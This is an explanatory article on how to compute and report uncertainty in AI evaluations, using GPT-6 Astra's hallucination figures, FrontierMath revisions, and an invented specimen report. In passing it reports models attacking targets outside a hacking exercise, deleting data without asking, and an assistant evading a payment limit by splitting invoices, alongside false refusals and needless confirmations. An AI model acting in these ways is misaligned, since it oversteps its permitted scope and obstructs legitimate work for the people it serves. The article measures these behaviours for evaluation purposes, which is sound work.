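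6. Count the verdicts that each judge declined to give, separately for each system and topic, and have people label those replies. If there are too many to label, report the lowest and highest rates they allow.

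## Reporting the results

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 with a published hallucination rate of 4.2%, compared with 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. An archived copy of the launch page from 5:20 that afternoon gave 2% and 9.4%. By the next evening, according to Fortune, OpenAI had restored the original figures. A spokesperson said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the run. That variation is large relative to a rate of 4.2%. Sol hallucinated about three times as often as Astra according to the first pair of figures, and almost five times as often according to the second.

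Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Fortune that the system card had hardly any detail about this test, not even the number of items. It is also unclear what counted as a hallucination. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists the figure as "Internal hallucination benchmark" among its alignment results. The post also mentions a "capability-hallucination evaluation" and reports that Astra is three times less likely than Sol to misstate its own capabilities. Since 12.2 divided by 4.2 is 2.9, about the same ratio, the published rate may cover only false claims about what the model can do. The system card's chapter on hallucinations instead covers factual errors in conversations that users had flagged.

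### Why the number of items matters

The usual 95% margin for a rate *p* measured on *n* independent items is:

margin = 1.96 × √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

If an evaluator repeatedly drew new sets of items and calculated the range from *p* − margin to *p* + margin each time, about 95% of those ranges would contain the true rate. For 4.2%, the margin on 500 items is 1.8 points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2.4% to 6.0%. On 5,000 items, the margin is 0.6 points and the range is 3.6% to 4.8%. With 500 items, the range for the revised figure of 2% is 0.8% to 3.2%, which overlaps with the range for 4.2%. With 5,000 items, the two ranges are well apart.

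Rerunning the same items should change a rate less than drawing new items would. Chance would barely explain a fall from 21 wrong answers to 10 on the same 500 items, and it would not plausibly explain a fall from 210 to 100 on 5,000. Both models' rates also fell, by 2.2 and 2.8 points, which suggests that OpenAI changed something that affected both, such as the grader, the items or the settings. OpenAI did not specify which in its explanation to Fortune.

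Readers can sometimes work out a missing item count from the scores. OpenAI also revised scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the percentages all suggest a total of 41 problems. For example, 97.6% would be 40 problems, 87.8% would be 36 and 78% would be 32. If the total was 41, the temporary drop in Claude Fable 5.1's score from 87.8% to 78% was a difference of four problems.

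### Small tests and rates near zero

The usual formula breaks down when a system makes no errors, because the margin is then zero however short the test. It is also too optimistic on small tests in general. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated thousands of evaluations with known true rates, and found that nominal 95% intervals on 100 questions contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which is:

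( *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / ( 1 + *z*²/*n* ), with *z* = 1.96

For 21 errors in 500 items, this gives 2.8% to 6.3% instead of 2.4% to 6.0%. The range moves up because a system with a true rate of 6.2% is more likely to make 21 or fewer errors than a system with a true rate of 2.5% is to make 21 or more.

A simple calculation works when there are no failures at all. If a system fails 1% of the time, the chance that it gets through 300 independent trials without a failure is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A perfect record on 300 trials is therefore still compatible with a failure rate of about 1%. In general, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. (The Wilson interval puts it slightly higher, at 1.3% for 300 trials, because it allows for error in both directions.)

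These limits apply only to trials like the ones in the test. In one set of very hard hacking exercises, Astra never attacked a decoy that OpenAI had planted outside the assigned target, but OpenAI warned that this result did not show how the model would behave elsewhere. In a different set of simulated hacking exercises, later run by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra carried out attacks outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. More runs of the first test would have narrowed its interval but would not have revealed this behavior.

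### Questions that share a source

All these formulas assume that the items are independent. Many tests break that assumption by asking several questions about one document or using many versions of one question. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect using school mathematics problems generated from templates. A model's score on 100 problems varied between draws with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems came from only ten templates. With ten templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the target score only about half the time.

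The standard correction multiplies the margin by:

√( 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ* )

Here *m* is the number of questions per source, and *ρ* is the correlation between results on questions from the same source. Qiu estimated *ρ* at 0.74 for the templates, so with ten questions per template the margin should be 2.8 times as wide as for unrelated questions. A hundred such questions give about as much information as 13 unrelated ones. For programming tasks from the same software project, *ρ* was only about 0.04, and 20 tasks per project would make the margin 1.3 times as wide. An evaluator therefore has to estimate the correlation from real results instead of assuming a value.

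*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a formula that calculates the margin directly from the groups in the test. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the formula made the margin three times as wide. But the method needs a reasonable number of groups. In Qiu's experiment, a related method that resampled whole templates produced intervals that contained the target 85% of the time with ten templates, but only 53% of the time on programming tasks from two projects. Widening the ordinary interval with a value of *ρ* from earlier results worked better, and those intervals contained the target 93% to 98% of the time on the tests with several problems per template.

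Hallucination tests are especially likely to have data points that aren't independent, because evaluators often take several claims from one answer or several answers from one conversation. Published results should report the number of documents or conversations alongside the number of claims.

### Repeated runs

Running each question several times reduces the error that comes from chance variation in a system's answers, but not the error that comes from the choice of questions. Miller gives an example in which the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. Two runs per question reduce the variance of the score by a third and four halve it, but no number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds.

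Evaluators also must not count repeated answers as extra questions. In Miller's example, 100 questions asked ten times each would give a margin of 6.2 points around a score of 50%. An evaluator who treated the results as 1,000 independent answers would report a margin of 3.1 points. The evaluator should instead average the runs for each question, then calculate the margin from the 100 averages.

Miller advises against setting the sampling temperature to zero to remove variation. The model would then always give its more likely answer, so its accuracy on a true-or-false question would go from 60% to 100%, or from 40% to 0%. This may make the overall score less precise, and the score would describe a system that most people don't use. Outputs can also vary at zero temperature, partly because of how providers batch requests.

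For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading AI chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff labelled several chatbots' repeated answers to 22 questions by hand, using five criteria that included factual accuracy and consistency. The questions ranged from simple facts to voter identification and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were reliable. The common faults were presenting old information as current and presenting the rules of one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. In a handful of cases the answers were clearly inconsistent, and one model abandoned a coherent answer altogether.

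Asking each chatbot the same 22 questions daily for ten weeks would produce 1,540 answers per chatbot. These would be good evidence of how consistently a chatbot answers those questions, but weak evidence of its error rate on others.

Consistency matters to users separately from accuracy. Suppose one chatbot gets the same two of 22 questions wrong every day, while another gets each question wrong on one day in eleven. Both have an error rate of 9%, and a test on a single day could not tell them apart. But asking again the next day would usually expose an error by the second chatbot and never one by the first. In a comparison of 22 models, *New Report*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), found such a difference between two tasks, one on simple tables and one on logical arguments. A set of models averaged about 83% on both, but their results on any one question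 were more consistent in the table task.

A change from Sunday to Monday may also have causes other than chance. The company may have updated the model, a web search may have returned different pages, or the facts may have changed. Evaluators can tell these causes apart only if they record the date, the model version and any retrieved pages with every answer, and keep the reference answers up to date.

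### Comparing two systems on the same items

Many of the same questions are usually hard for both systems in a comparison, and an evaluator can use this overlap to compare them more precisely. Suppose an old and a new version of a system answer the same 500 questions.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 430 | 10 |
| Old version wrong | 25 | 35 |

The old version is wrong on 60 questions (12%) and the new one on 45 (9%). If the evaluator treats these as separate tests, the difference of 3 points has a margin of 3.8, so it could easily be due to chance. But the 465 questions on which the versions had the same result say nothing about which is better. The paired margin depends on the *b* questions that only one version got wrong and the *c* that only the other got wrong:

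margin = 1.96 × √( *b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n* ) / *n*

With *b* = 25 and *c* = 10, the margin of error is 2.3 points. The improvement is probably real, though it could be from 0.7 to 5.3 points. To do this calculation, other people need the evaluator to publish the four counts or the result for each question, not just two separate error rates.

Detecting small differences takes many questions, even with pairing. In one of Miller's examples, an evaluator needs about 970 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference. Detecting a 1-point difference would take nine times as many.

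OpenAI's system card for Astra documents one comparison much better than it documents its hallucination figure. OpenAI simulated Astra and Sol on the same 54,218 internal programming tasks, and its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without asking, in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. OpenAI describes this as 53% fewer. From the counts, a reader can calculate that the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. The range might be narrower if OpenAI also published how many tasks produced a flag for both models.

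### Published guidance and its disagreements

Two public bodies issued general guidance in 2026. In January, NIST published *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft set of voluntary practices for choosing tests, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, built on that draft in *Best Practice* (2026). The Network recommends that evaluators record the model version, provider, prompts, settings and code version. It also recommends that they keep full logs, check automated graders against people and report uncertainty.

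Miller recommends calculating uncertainty with the usual formula for any test with a large number of questions, while Bowyer and colleagues consider it unsafe below a few hundred questions. The disagreement has little effect on large tests, where the methods give nearly the same answer. Wilson intervals are just as easy to compute, so there is little reason not to use them for simple rates.

NIST raises the more basic issue of what the interval should cover. Benchmark accuracy is a system's performance on the exact questions in the test, so the interval only needs to reflect variation between runs. Generalized accuracy is its performance on the wider set of questions that the test represents, so the interval must also reflect the choice of questions and is wider. Two systems may therefore differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Miller's formulas are for generalized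 accuracy and overstate the uncertainty if applied to benchmark accuracy. NIST also proposes statistical models that estimate the difficulty of each question. They produced narrower intervals for 22 AI models on three benchmarks, but they rely on more assumptions, which the evaluator has to state and check.

The Network and OpenAI also differ on settings. The Network accepts that evaluators may adapt prompts to each model to find out what it can do, provided they use items that don't count toward the final score. OpenAI reports the best result at any effort level. If five effort levels all had a true hallucination rate of 4.2% and their results on 500 items varied independently, the lowest of the five measured rates would average about 3.2%. Choosing the effort level on one set of items and measuring the rate on another would remove this advantage.

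The Network's guidance excludes refusal testing, along with tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. Evaluators who test refusal can still apply most of its advice on records, graders and uncertainty, but they have to decide for themselves how to define constraints and false refusals.

### How far evaluators follow the guidance

Compliance is poor on basic points. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) collected results for more than 22,000 models from leaderboards, papers and testing software, and converted them into a standard record. It then checked how often each detail was available, on average, across 31 source formats.

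| Detail | Available |
|---|---|
| Model name | 100% |
| Link to the test or its data | 96% |
| Sample size for the uncertainty estimate | 30% |
| Platform that ran the model | 27% |
| Sampling temperature | 23% |
| Maximum length of the output | 23% |

The collection depends on what people happened to publish or contribute, so these percentages don't measure the habits of any one laboratory. OpenAI's reporting varies even within the Astra system card. The card includes 95% intervals for one set of tests on prompts designed to defeat the model's safeguards, exact counts for the programming comparison and a dated list of corrections, but its text doesn't include the number of items behind the hallucination results. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 gives the number of requests and runs behind its cybersecurity refusal rates.

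### What a report should state

A system's name rarely identifies exactly what the evaluator tested. OpenAI warns that the comparison figures for older models in its system card may come from later versions of those models than the ones it originally tested. Fortune reports that OpenAI raised Sol's score on one cybersecurity test from 5.5% to 11.5%, then considered reversing the change because the higher score came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy. A report therefore needs to state the exact version, the date, the provider, the reasoning effort and the sampling settings.

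The report should also include the prompts, tools and surrounding software. Batzner and colleagues cite a case in which LLaMA 65B scored either 63.7 or 48.8 on the same multiple-choice test, depending on the testing software. If another model answers when the first one refuses, the report should name that model and state how often this happened. OpenAI notes that it used Claude Opus 5 in this way when it tested Fable 5.1 on health questions.

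Readers need to know the number of test items, the number of independent sources and how the evaluator chose them. They also need the count of every outcome, including abstentions, refusals, partial answers, crashes and replies that the grader could not label. They can use these counts to recompute rates with a different denominator, but the report should still state which denominator the headline rate uses. It should also give the grader's name, version and measured error rates for this system, and report each main rate with an interval and the range over repeated runs.

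Finally, a report needs a log of changes. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Fortune that late revisions are common, and that companies should report what changed in the assessment when they revise a score. OpenAI's log for the system card is a partial example. Its 22 September entry records that OpenAI corrected Astra's health scores after finding a misconfiguration, but omits the old values. Batzner and colleagues go further with their records. Nobody can edit a record after it is accepted, and any correction or retraction is a separate, visible entry.

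### Cost and secrecy

Most items on the list take little time to report, because the testing software already has the model version, settings, prompts and counts when it runs. Batzner and colleagues provide programs that convert the logs of three widely used testing tools into their standard record. Good records also save the expense of repeating runs, which the same researchers estimate at hundreds of thousands of dollars for their collection.

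Repeated runs and human labels are expensive, and the Network acknowledges that what evaluators with few resources should do first is still an open question. A sensible order is to publish the counts and settings every time, have people check a random sample of the grader's labels, and spend what remains on additional independent questions. Extra runs of the same questions come after that, unless the evaluator wants to measure consistency. A small test is still useful if it is reported with an interval that reflects its uncertainty.

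Secrecy is a more serious objection, because publishing the questions risks contamination, and harmful requests or users' conversations may be unsafe to publish for other reasons. But an evaluator can report the number of items, the outcome counts, the grader's error rates and a description of the sources without revealing any questions. Batzner and colleagues' standard record puts individual questions and replies in a separate, optional file, so an evaluator can share the overall results without them. An evaluator can also publish a few sample items and let an independent reviewer see the rest. NIST has started a programme that tests models on data they have not seen, beginning with models that handle images as well as text (PYMNTS, *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*).

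These measures reduce the drawback of secrecy but don't remove it. Outsiders can't find faulty reference answers in questions they can't read, so a private test needs a reviewer who does not work for the developer.

### A specimen report

Tally 3.2 is an invented assistant that pays invoices and answers questions about payment rules. It must not pay more than £500 without a manager's approval. Its confidence results come from the 100-answer calibration example, with 25 abstentions added, and its refusal counts come from system B.

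| Set-up | |
|---|---|
| System | Tally 3.2, tested 9–13 November 2026 through the customer product, filter on |
| Model and settings | Model M, version of 14 October 2026, medium reasoning effort, temperature 1 |
| Fallback | Model L answers if the filter stops a prompt (2 of 525 prompts, labelled by final outcome) |
| Prompts and tools | Full prompts published; simulated payment software for requests, no tools for questions |
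| Questions | 125, each from a different page of official guidance; private, with ten samples published |
| Requests | 200 matched pairs, one request in each breaking the £500 rule; two people confirmed which |
| Confidence | The system states the probability that its answer is right, after answering |
| Graders | Two people labelled all 525 replies and agreed on 507 before discussion; a program checked payments |
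| Model judge, for comparison | Found 173 of 176 refusals; wrongly flagged 4 of the other 224 replies to requests |
| Runs | Five; the counts below are from the first, as planned before the test |

| Result | Count | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 63 of 125 | 50% | 42% to 59% |
| Questions answered wrongly | 37 of 125 | 30% | 22% to 38% |
| Questions not attempted | 25 of 125 | 20% | 14% to 28% |
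| Hallucination rate (wrong / attempted) | 37 of 100 | 37% | 28% to 47% |
| Right when 95% confident | 30 of 40 | 75% | 60% to 86% |
| Right when 70% confident | 18 of 30 | 60% | 42% to 75% |
| Right when 50% confident | 15 of 30 | 50% | 33% to 67% |
| Violating requests declined | 170 of 200 | 85% | 79% to 89% |
| Violating requests partly done | 12 of 200 | 6% | 3% to 10% |
| Violating requests paid (10 directly, 8 by splitting the invoice) | 18 of 200 | 9% | 6% to 14% |
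| Permitted requests declined | 6 of 200 | 3% | 1% to 6% |

Tally's expected calibration error is 0.11 on the 100 questions it attempted, with one group per stated confidence value. A perfectly calibrated system would average an error of about 0.05 by chance. The Brier score is 0.241 and the AUROC is 0.62. Tally is overconfident when it states 95%.

Tally completed 188 of the 194 permitted requests it did not decline, asked for needless confirmation on four, and failed on two.

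Across five runs, the calibration error ranged from 0.09 to 0.13, and the system refused 83% to 87% of violating requests and 2% to 4% of permitted requests.

The permitted requests are deliberately close to the £500 rule, so the false refusal rate is probably higher than it would be in ordinary use. The test covers only one rule and only requests in English.

On 20 November, the evaluator corrected a faulty reference answer. This changed the count from 62 right and 38 wrong answers to 63 right and 37 wrong.

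### Questions to ask of any report

1. What exactly counts as one hallucination or one refusal? A label such as "internal hallucination benchmark" is not a definition.

2. Do the outcome counts add up to the number of items? Missing items may be refusals, crashes or replies that the judge declined to grade.

3. Would the ranking change with another denominator? If so, the choice of system depends on whether wrong answers or abstentions cost the user more.

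4. How many items separate the two systems? A gap of ten percentage points can be four problems.

5. How many independent sources did the items come from, and does the interval allow for this?

6. Can customers use the version, settings and filters in the test, and did the evaluator choose the settings on the same items that produced the score?

7. How often is the grader wrong about this particular system, and who checked?

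8. For a rate of zero, how many trials were there, and how closely do they resemble the intended use?

9. Has any figure changed since publication, and are the old value and the reason still there to read?
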